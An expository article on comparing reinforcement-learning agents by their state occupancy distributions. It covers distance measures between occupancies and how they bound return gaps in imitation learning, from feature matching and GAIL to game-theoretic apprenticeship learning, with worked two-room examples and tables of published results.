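# Comparing agents by their state occupancy distributions rather than their rewards

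## Occupancy distributions, rewards and the distances between them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from a numerical reward. Researchers can judge how similar two agents are by comparing the rewards they pursue, or by comparing their behaviour, measured by how often each agent ends up in each situation. Both comparisons are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and two agents can be similar by one comparison but different by the other.

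One reason to compare agents by their behaviour is that rewards are hard to write down. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and other things that are hard to measure. Designers often write a proxy reward instead, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward they have in mind. Anyone who can run the agent can record which states it visits without having to specify a reward. But people can learn little about alignment from this record unless they compare it with the record of an agent they already trust.

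### States, policies and occupancy

In a Markov decision process, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, possibly at random.

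Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards.

In a very small building, an agent begins in a start state with two doors, goes through one into room L or room R, and stays there for good. The discount factor is 0.9. Agent A enters room L with probability 0.9, and agent B enters it with probability 0.5.

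The occupancy distribution of a policy $\pi$ records how often, discounted over time, the policy visits each state:

$$\mu_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies add up to 1. Both agents are in the start state only at step 0, so the start state's occupancy is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The remaining 0.9 is split between the two rooms according to how likely the agent is to choose each door. In the order start, L, R, agent A has occupancies (0.1, 0.81, 0.09) and agent B has (0.1, 0.45, 0.45).

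*Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a less formal way to read these numbers. Suppose that a run ends with probability 0.1 after every step, so that runs last ten steps on average. The occupancy of a state is then its share of all the visits in many such runs. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, leave out the factor $1-\gamma$ and count expected visits directly, which gives 1, 8.1 and 0.9 for agent A.

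An occupancy distribution depends on both the policy and the environment. If the left door jams half the time and sends the agent into R instead, agent A's policy is unchanged but its occupancies become (0.1, 0.405, 0.495). Some distributions are impossible under any policy. For example, no policy in this building could make the agent spend half its discounted time at the start. A state's occupancy depends on how often the agent starts there, arrives from other states, or stays put, and Syed and colleagues express this as a set of equations, the Bellman flow constraints. For agent A and room L, the equation is $0.81 = 0.9 \times (0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.81)$, which means that the occupancy of L equals the discounted occupancy arriving from the start state plus that of the agent remaining in L. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the constraints for every state are the occupancies of some policy.

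### Return is reward weighted by occupancy

Many rewards depend on the action as well as the state. For these, researchers use the state-action occupancy $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The average return follows from it in one line. Write the expected reward at each step as a sum over states and actions, then exchange the order of the two sums:

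$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

If the reward is 1 per step in room L and 0 everywhere else, agent A's occupancy-weighted reward is 0.81. Its average return is 8.1, which is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. This factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is better, and the rewards below leave it out.

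The formula implies that two agents with the same state-action occupancy earn the same average return under every reward function of states and actions, including those nobody has written down.

State-action occupancy also determines the policy, wherever the agent goes. To recover the probability of an action, divide the occupancy of the state-action pair by the occupancy of the state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')}.$$

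Agent A has occupancy 0.09 on "start, go left" and 0.01 on "start, go right", and dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives the agent's probabilities of going left and right, 0.9 and 0.1. In states the agent never visits, the formula divides zero by zero. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that equal state-action occupancies imply equal policies in the visited states, but not necessarily in others. They adapt an example with several agents in which learners match the experts' state-action occupancy exactly, yet one player can still gain by deviating, because the experts' record contains nothing about how to respond in the states that the deviation leads to. The possible gain grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about as large as it could be.

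Occupancy also discards the order of events. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, show this with an agent that has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". The agent counts its steps, continuing a fixed number of times before it stops. They prove that for every policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy. If the counting agent continues three times and the discount is 0.9, the matching memoryless policy continues with probability of about 0.79 at every step. The two earn the same average return, but the counting agent's runs all have the same length, while the memoryless policy sometimes stops at once and sometimes continues for a long time. Equal occupancy is therefore not enough for someone who cares about the worst run as much as the average one.

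State occupancy without the actions guarantees even less. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states and two players, in which two different pairs of policies both spend a third of their time in each state. Their state occupancies are therefore identical, but one pair averages a reward of 2/3 per step and the other averages −1, because the reward depends on how the players move between the states. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much detail the designer includes in the state. If breaking the furniture in room L does not change the recorded state, an agent that breaks it can have the same state occupancy as one that leaves it alone.

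### Six measures of distance

We can compare two agents by comparing their occupancy distributions, $p$ and $q$, where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the two agents' occupancies of state $s$. For continuous states, such as a car's position, the sums below become integrals.

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_s |p(s)-q(s)|.$$

Total variation distance depends only on how much probability the two distributions place differently. For agents A and B it is $\tfrac12(0 + 0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36$. An observer who sees a single visit, equally likely to come from either agent, can therefore guess the agent correctly at most 68% of the time. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) uses a convention that omits the half, which would make the distance 0.72.

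**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

KL divergence responds most to states that the first agent visits often and the second rarely visits. From A to B it is $0.81\ln 1.8 + 0.09\ln 0.2$, or about 0.33, and from B to A it is about 0.46. Because KL is not symmetric, it is not a distance in the strict sense, and anyone who reports it has to give the direction.

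**Chi-squared divergence** squares the differences and divides by the second agent's probability:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s \frac{(p(s)-q(s))^2}{q(s)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence of A relative to B is $2 \times 0.36^2/0.45 = 0.576$. Chi-squared responds to the same kind of mismatch as KL, but much more steeply. Suppose agent A went left with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9. Total variation from B would rise only from 0.36 to 0.44, while KL from B to A would rise from 0.46 to 1.45. Chi-squared from B to A would rise from 1.6 to almost 22, nearly all of it from the room that A had almost stopped visiting.

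**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$. In the usual form, which *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) gives,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Like KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence responds to relative differences, but it is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. For A and B it is 0.09.

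These four measures are all f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_s q(s)\,f\big(p(s)/q(s)\big)$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The formula depends only on the probabilities of each state, so its value is the same whether rooms L and R are adjacent or at opposite ends of a city.

**Wasserstein-1 distance** does depend on that. Treat each distribution as a pile of earth, and find the plan that turns one pile into the other with the least carrying:

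$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(x,y)\big],$$

where a plan pairs each bit of mass at $x$ in $P$ with a destination $y$ in $Q$, and $d$ is the distance between them. It responds to how much probability has to move and how far. Turning A's occupancy into B's means carrying 0.36 from L to R, so the result is 0.36 times the distance between the rooms. At one metre apart it is 0.36, and at ten metres 3.6, while every f-divergence stays where it was. The simplest case is in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026): with all of one distribution at 0 and all of the other at 10, the Wasserstein distance is 10.

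A third agent, C, always goes left, so its occupancies are (0.1, 0.9, 0). Because agent B spends 0.45 of its discounted time in a room that C never visits, the KL and chi-squared divergences from B to C are both infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.45 times the distance between the rooms.

| Measure | A to B | B to A | B to C | C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
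| KL | 0.33 | 0.46 | infinite | 0.62 |
| Chi-squared | 0.58 | 1.60 | infinite | 0.90 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Wasserstein-1, rooms 10 m apart | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

This problem is common when states are continuous. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) considers two distributions spread along parallel lines a distance $\theta$ apart. The lines share no points when $\theta > 0$, so total variation is 1, KL is infinite and Jensen–Shannon is $\ln 2$, however small the gap. All three drop to zero only when the lines coincide, whereas Wasserstein-1 equals $\theta$. If two robots drove down the same corridor a centimetre apart, their occupancy distributions would be as different as possible under these f-divergences but nearly identical under Wasserstein-1.

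That is an advantage only if the distance between states reflects what matters. A one-centimetre difference in position is harmless in a corridor but may not be at the edge of a platform. Someone has to choose $d$, and for state-action occupancies it must also account for differences between actions. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) uses Wasserstein-1 between occupancies as a distance between policies, and adds a distance between states to a distance between actions.

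**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, turns each state into a list of features, averages the features over each distribution and measures the gap between the two averages. The features may be infinitely many, because the calculation needs only a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two states are. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

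$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y'),$$

with $x, x'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $y, y'$ from $Q$. It responds to whatever differences the kernel's features can express. In the building, let each state have similarity 1 with itself and let the two rooms have similarity $\kappa$. The MMD between A and B is then $0.36\sqrt{2(1-\kappa)}$. If the kernel treats the rooms as unrelated ($\kappa = 0$) the result is 0.51, and if it treats them as the same room ($\kappa = 1$) the result is zero, however differently the agents behave.

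The choice of kernel can therefore make MMD miss a difference completely. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that share a mean and a variance but differ in shape. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal, but some differences are still easier to detect than others. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) compared MMD with smoothed versions of the f-divergences. MMD was the best at detecting smooth ripples in a uniform distribution. When the difference was a narrow spike on an exponential curve, MMD often missed small spikes, and a smoothed chi-squared measure did best. An agent that behaves normally except in one rare kind of situation produces a difference more like the spike than the ripples.

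Total variation, Wasserstein-1 and MMD have something in common that ties them back to reward. Each equals the largest difference in average value that any function $f$ in some class shows between the two distributions, and so each is an integral probability metric:

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\big|.$$

For total variation, the class contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. For Wasserstein-1, it contains functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and for MMD, functions that are smooth in a sense the kernel defines. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, total variation is the only measure that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. Any function of the state could be a reward, so each of these distances is the largest gap in average reward between two agents over all rewards in its class.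 A small distance can therefore limit how far the agents' returns differ.

### Equal reward and equal occupancy

Suppose both rooms give a reward of 1 per step. Agents A, B and C then all earn 0.9, and all three are optimal. The distances between their occupancies do not change, and neither does any number in the table. Agents can therefore have the same reward function and earn the same reward but still have different occupancies.

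Such ties are common enough that researchers deliberately search for them. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, used MMD between agents' trajectories to find sets of policies that perform well in distinct ways, on standard benchmarks and a healthcare task, so that a domain expert could choose among them. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) requires every policy to earn at least a set fraction of the best possible return, then pushes the policies' state occupancies apart. To do this, it reverses the sign of a quantity that researchers first derived for imitating an expert. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) also measures diversity using pairwise distances between occupancies, on the grounds that occupancy describes behaviour in the same way in any domain.

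An occupancy distance can therefore raise a false alarm. Ribero and colleagues met a version of this problem in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model. The usual standard is that the result should be indistinguishable from a model retrained without those examples. But their MMD test also rejected models that had been retrained from scratch without them, using only a different batch size or half as many training steps. The distributions did differ, but the difference was irrelevant to whether the examples' influence had been removed. When they tested instead whether a model was closer to the retrained model or to the original, the legitimate retrainings passed.

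The implication also fails in the other direction, because the reward cannot be inferred from occupancy. Agent A's occupancies are the same whether the reward is 1 for L and 0 for R or the reverse. A beats B by 0.81 to 0.45 in the first case and loses by 0.09 to 0.45 in the second, but the distance between them is 0.36 in both. Syed and colleagues likewise argue that an observer who can count the visits to every state-action pair, without knowing how much each is worth, knows essentially nothing about which policies are better.

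Assuming that the agent is optimal narrows down the possible reward functions only a little. Agent C's behaviour is optimal if room L gives more reward than room R by any margin, or if both give the same reward. It is optimal even if every reward is zero. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* notes that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour have to rule out this degenerate answer. These methods produce a set of possible reward functions, and choosing one requires something beyond the observed behaviour.

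Agents with different rewards can have the same state-action occupancy. This hardly matters while the environment stays the same, because such agents earn equal returns under any reward function, but it matters when the environment changes. For example, two agents might both always go left, one because its reward is 1 in room L and 0.9 in room R, the other because its reward is 1 in L and −1 in R. None of the six measures can distinguish them. If the left door is then locked and the agents can wait outside for a reward of zero, the first agent enters R and the second stays outside. Comparing their reward functions would have revealed this difference in advance, but usually nobody has a learned agent's reward function, and the one its designers wrote may be a poor guide to the one they meant. It is unclear which comparison tells us more about whether an agent does what we want, since comparing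 rewards requires a reward function, while comparing occupancies requires a trusted agent and an environment that doesn't change.

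## Copying an expert whose reward is unknown

In imitation learning, a learner tries to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recordings of the expert. Comparing occupancies suits this setting because the expert serves as the trusted agent and its reward function is unknown. The people who train the learner still hope that it will earn a good return under that reward, so they need to know how closely it must resemble the expert for the two returns to be close.

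### Matching the expert's average features

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) they said they did not believe they could write a reward function for "driving well". It is easier to list the things that matter, such as speed and following distance, than to decide how much each one matters. They therefore assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$ of $k$ known features of the state, $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

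Since the return is a discounted sum of rewards, the weights can be taken outside the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot m_\pi .$$

The vector $m_\pi$ holds the policy's average features, weighted by occupancy and multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that the learner's vector is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's vector $m_E$. Then

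$$|w\cdot m_\pi - w\cdot m_E| \le \|w\|_2\,\|m_\pi - m_E\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. The final bound does not contain the weights, so the learner's return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's whichever of the listed features the expert values.

In the two-room building, let the features be "in room L" and "in room R", and let agent A be the expert. Agent A's average features are (8.1, 0.9) and agent B's are (4.5, 4.5). The distance between them is 5.1. If the reward is 1 in L and 0 in R, the returns differ by 3.6, which is within the bound.

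Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy with a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its average features.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

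Step 2 is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. When the loop stops, no weights exist under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by more than $\epsilon$. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than the number of features. The final weights may be quite unlike the expert's, but the guarantee depends only on the features matching.

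They tested the method in a simulated highway, where the learner's car moves at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features record which lane the car is in, or which side it has left the road on, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The table gives the share of time for the demonstration, then for the learned policy.

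| Style | In collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0%, 0% | 20%, 23% | 60%, 60% | 7%, 8% |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 12%, 13% | 47%, 32% | 47%, 58% | 0%, 0% |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 71%, 74% | 29%, 26% |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 29%, 27% | 71%, 73% |
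| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6%, 5% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The largest mismatch is in the nasty style, where the copy hits cars about as often as the demonstrator but spends much less time in the middle lane. If the true reward had been for driving in the middle lane, the copy would have earned 0.32 per step, compared with the demonstrator's 0.47. The experiment had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure returns. Instead, they compared the features and judged by eye that the styles matched. They did measure returns in a separate test on a 128 by 128 grid with hidden rewards, where their method needed far fewer demonstrations to come close to the expert's return than methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

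### The largest return gap over a class of rewards

The same argument works without a list of features. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for a policy's average return under reward $R$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be any class of rewards that contains $R$ (and, for every reward, its negative). Since return is reward weighted by occupancy,

$$|J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_E)| = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big|\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,R\Big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,f .$$

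The inequality replaces the unknown reward with the worst one in the class. The supremum on the right is the integral probability metric between the two occupancies. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe ordinary imitation learning as a search for the policy whose return is closest to the expert's under the worst reward with values between 0 and 1.

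For agents A and B, the classes that *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) gives for total variation and Wasserstein-1, and *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) for MMD, work out as follows:

| Distance | Rewards in the class | A to B | Reward with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Highest and lowest values differ by at most 1 | 0.36 | 1 in L, 0 in R |
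| Wasserstein-1, rooms 10 m apart | Change by at most 1 per metre | 3.6 | 10 in L, 0 in R |
| MMD, rooms unrelated | Squares of the rewards add up to at most 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 in L, −0.71 in R |

We can check the bounds with the earlier reward of 1 in L and 0 in R, which gives agent A 0.36 more per step than agent B. The start state has no effect because both agents spend equal time there. Total variation gives exactly this gap. The reward changes by 0.1 per metre between the rooms, so the Wasserstein bound is 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36, which is also exact. The MMD bound of 0.51 is looser because the worst-case reward for MMD is positive in L and negative in R. It equals Abbeel and Ng's bound of 5.1 with the factor of 10 removed. Feature matching is a case of MMD in which the kernel is the dot product of the two states' features.

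If the reward lies outside the class, a small distance does not guarantee that the copy earns about as much reward as the expert. This is why MMD cannot distinguish A from B when its kernel treats the two rooms as the same place, since every reward in its class then has the same value in both rooms. Abbeel and Ng mention "not changing lanes too often" as something drivers care about, but the features in their highway experiment record only the current lane, so a copy could spend the right share of time in each lane and still change lanes constantly. They do show that if the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features, the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two.

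The bound also applies only to the environment in which somebody measured the occupancies.

### Training against a classifier

Inverse reinforcement learning is slow because it usually runs a full round of reinforcement learning for every reward it tries. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked what policy this method would eventually produce if it could consider every possible reward function, and whether one could get that policy directly.

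They work with costs, but the argument is the same with rewards. For a given reward $R$, reinforcement learning picks the occupancy $\rho$ with the highest return, plus a bonus $H(\rho)$ for acting randomly, which makes the best policy unique. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward under which the expert compares best with the policy that reinforcement learning would find:

$$\min_R\,\max_\rho\;\Big[H(\rho) + \sum_{s,a}(\rho-\rho_E)\,R\Big].$$

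The possible occupancies form a convex set, and the expression in brackets is concave in $\rho$ and linear in $R$. A standard theorem then lets the minimum and maximum change places:

$$\max_\rho\;\Big[H(\rho) + \min_R\sum_{s,a}(\rho-\rho_E)\,R\Big].$$

If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the expert does, a sufficiently negative reward on that pair makes the inner sum arbitrarily low. If the learner visits the pair less often, a large positive reward does the same. The sum is bounded below only when $\rho = \rho_E$, where it is zero for every reward, so the outer maximum must choose the expert's occupancy. The inferred reward serves to raise or lower the learner's visits until they equal the expert's, and an algorithm that matches the occupancies another way does not need it.

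An exact match is a poor goal in practice. A few recordings cover only a tiny part of a large environment, and a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the reward function, which replaces the exact match with a distance that the learner reduces. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of features as rewards gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Ho and Ermon chose one that allows much more varied rewards and makes the distance the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

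Nobody can compute this divergence directly from a few recordings in a large environment, so their algorithm, GAIL, estimates it with a discriminator, a neural network $D$ that classifies state-action pairs. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust $D$ so that its output moves towards 1 on the learner's pairs and towards 0 on the expert's.
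3. Use $-\ln D(s,a)$ as a reward, and improve the policy by one small step of reinforcement learning.

In the building, suppose that A is the expert, B is the learner, and the discriminator's only input is the room. The best possible discriminator outputs the learner's share of the combined occupancy for each room, which is $0.45/(0.81+0.45) = 0.36$ in L and $0.45/(0.09+0.45) = 0.83$ in R. The resulting rewards are 1.03 in L and 0.18 in R, so the learner starts to go left more often. Once its occupancies equal A's, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is 0.69 in both rooms, so changing how often the learner goes left would not increase its reward.

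Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a humanoid body with 17 controls. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, recorded short demonstrations of about 50 steps each, and then hid the reward from the learners. The table gives each learner's return for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%.

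| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1, 10 | 29%, 87% | 100%, 100% |
| Acrobot | 1, 10 | 56%, 84% | 98%, 97% |
| Mountain Car | 1, 10 | 62%, 76% | 97%, 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 4, 25 | −4%, 84% | 101%, 108% |
| Hopper | 4, 25 | 1%, 95% | 101%, 100% |
| Walker | 4, 25 | 0%, 24% | 73%, 102% |
| Ant | 4, 25 | 39%, 77% | 76%, 98% |
| Humanoid | 80, 240 | 13%, 59% | 107%, 108% |
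| Reacher | 4, 18 | 82%, 98% | −61%, 89% |

With four demonstrations, or about 200 recorded steps, GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper, while behavioural cloning did no better than a random policy. Cloning was also erratic on Walker, where it scored 89% with 11 demonstrations but 19% with 18. On Reacher, in which a short arm reaches for a target, cloning did better than GAIL, which did worse than a random policy when given four demonstrations.

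The usual explanation for cloning's failures is that its errors compound. A clone learns what to do only in the states the expert visited, so one small mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state where its next action is little better than a guess. Bergerault and colleagues give bounds that reflect this. If a single learner's action probabilities differ from the expert's by $\epsilon$ on average in the expert's states, its return can fall short by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $100\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. If its state-action occupancy differs by $\epsilon$ in total, the shortfall is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\epsilon$. The second bound is smaller because the occupancy error already includes the effect of visiting the wrong states.

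GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. It used about 25 million simulator steps on most of the harder tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning used none. Ho and Ermon also ran two methods that match hand-picked features, and the results show how much the class of rewards matters. Matching average features equalled the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations, but on Ant it did worse than a random policy, whichever set of demonstrations it used. They reported return throughout, which is evidence that the method works but does not measure how close the occupancies became. They also trained and tested every policy in the same simulator.

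### When the expert is a bad driver

The learner hit other cars because it successfully copied the nasty driver. In 2007, Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's bound limits the return gap in both directions. It guarantees that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

Their remedy is to use something that people often know about the reward, namely which features are good and which are bad. If the designer defines the features so that more of each is better, the true weights cannot be negative. Syed and Schapire then treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an adversary chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1, trying to make the learner look as bad as possible next to the expert. The value of the game is

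$$v^* = \max_\pi\,\min_w\; w\cdot(m_\pi - m_E).$$

This value is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary chooses first, and for any fixed weights the best policy gets at least as much reward as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the value is positive, and the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

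Suppose that agent B is now the expert, and we know only that time in room L is good and time in room R is bad. Agent C, which always goes left, spends 0.9 of its discounted time in L and none in R, while B spends 0.45 in each. C is better on both measures, so the game favours C. A method that matches occupancy would return B, and would count C's improvement as an error of 0.45 in total variation.

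Syed and Schapire's algorithm begins with equal weights on all the features and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. At the end, it mixes all the policies it has found. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method on another simulated highway, with features that reward speed and penalise collisions and leaving the road.

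| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Copy by feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Copy by feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-theoretic learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching copied both experts' faults. The game-theoretic learner did better than the bad expert on every feature, but with the fast expert it still had a collision every two seconds. The fast expert drove at top speed, and the adversary could put all the weight on speed, so slowing down would have made the learner score worse than the expert. With no expert, the algorithm drove at medium speed and hit nothing, so for avoiding collisions, the fast expert's demonstration was worse than none.

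Behaviour alone does not reveal which of an expert's habits are mistakes, so the learner's improvement over the expert depends entirely on the signs of the features, which are information about the reward. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that if the designer does this for every feature, the value of the game is zero and the learner goes back to copying the expert.

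### Occupancy matching in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 account is still the standard one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that imitation "reduces to matching occupancy measures" and treats the choice of distance as the main remaining decision. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses self-play training as adversarial imitation in a single-step setting. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes PARED, a method that reduces each response to a set of features and trains the model against a discriminator that receives only those features. The model therefore matches people only in the properties that the features capture, the same limit that applied to the highway drivers.

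The case against behavioural cloning has weakened. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, cite work from 2024 showing that cloning has no disadvantage against methods that query the expert during training if the learner's network can represent the expert's policy accurately. In their own experiments on four standard control tasks, cloning did well when the learner's network was as large as the expert's and got worse as the learner's network shrank. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning guarantees a small divergence from the expert only if its class of rewards can approximate the expert well, and cloning requires the same of its class of policies. Cloning even has an advantage over adversarial methods when the environment is random. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial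 Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes this to cloning only having to match actions, whereas an adversarial method has to estimate the expert's occupancy, and random transitions make that estimate noisier.

Viano and colleagues also built a learner, OVI, that matches the expert's return without behaving like the expert. OVI asks the expert what to do in the states it visits, and looks for a policy that does well under every plausible estimate of how valuable each action is. They compared it with DAgger, an older method that also questions the expert but tries to copy the answers, in an artificial environment with a huge number of equally good policies. During training, DAgger's total variation distance from the expert's trajectories fell while OVI's stayed the same, yet OVI closed the gap in return much faster. Ranking the two learners by their distance from the expert would therefore have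 favored the one with the lower return. This is consistent with the return-gap bound, which guarantees a small gap when the distance is small but doesn't imply a large gap when the distance is large.

OVI needs an expert who answers questions during training, and Viano and colleagues prove that recorded demonstrations cannot replace those answers in general. Knowing the reward is not enough either. In two-step tasks they construct, a learner that knows the exact reward function but not where its actions lead still needs a number of rounds that grows with the number of states.

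Lazzati and Metelli note that experts in finance and driving often care about risk, which occupancy does not capture. They propose matching the whole distribution of returns instead, with the mismatch measured by Wasserstein distance. They prove that in one three-step task, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, every memoryless policy is at least 0.5 from the expert by this distance. Their main algorithms therefore give the learner a memory of the reward it has collected so far. These algorithms also require the expert's reward function, although imitation is meant to work without it.

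An occupancy record can add to the usual measures of imitation, as a recent robotics test shows. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a clone on 27 minutes of human play of Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The clone followed the ball and reacted when it changed direction, but a map of the clone's peg positions showed that it spent its time against the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go. Sohm and colleagues attribute this to collisions, which push the peg into unfamiliar places that the clone has never learned to come back from.

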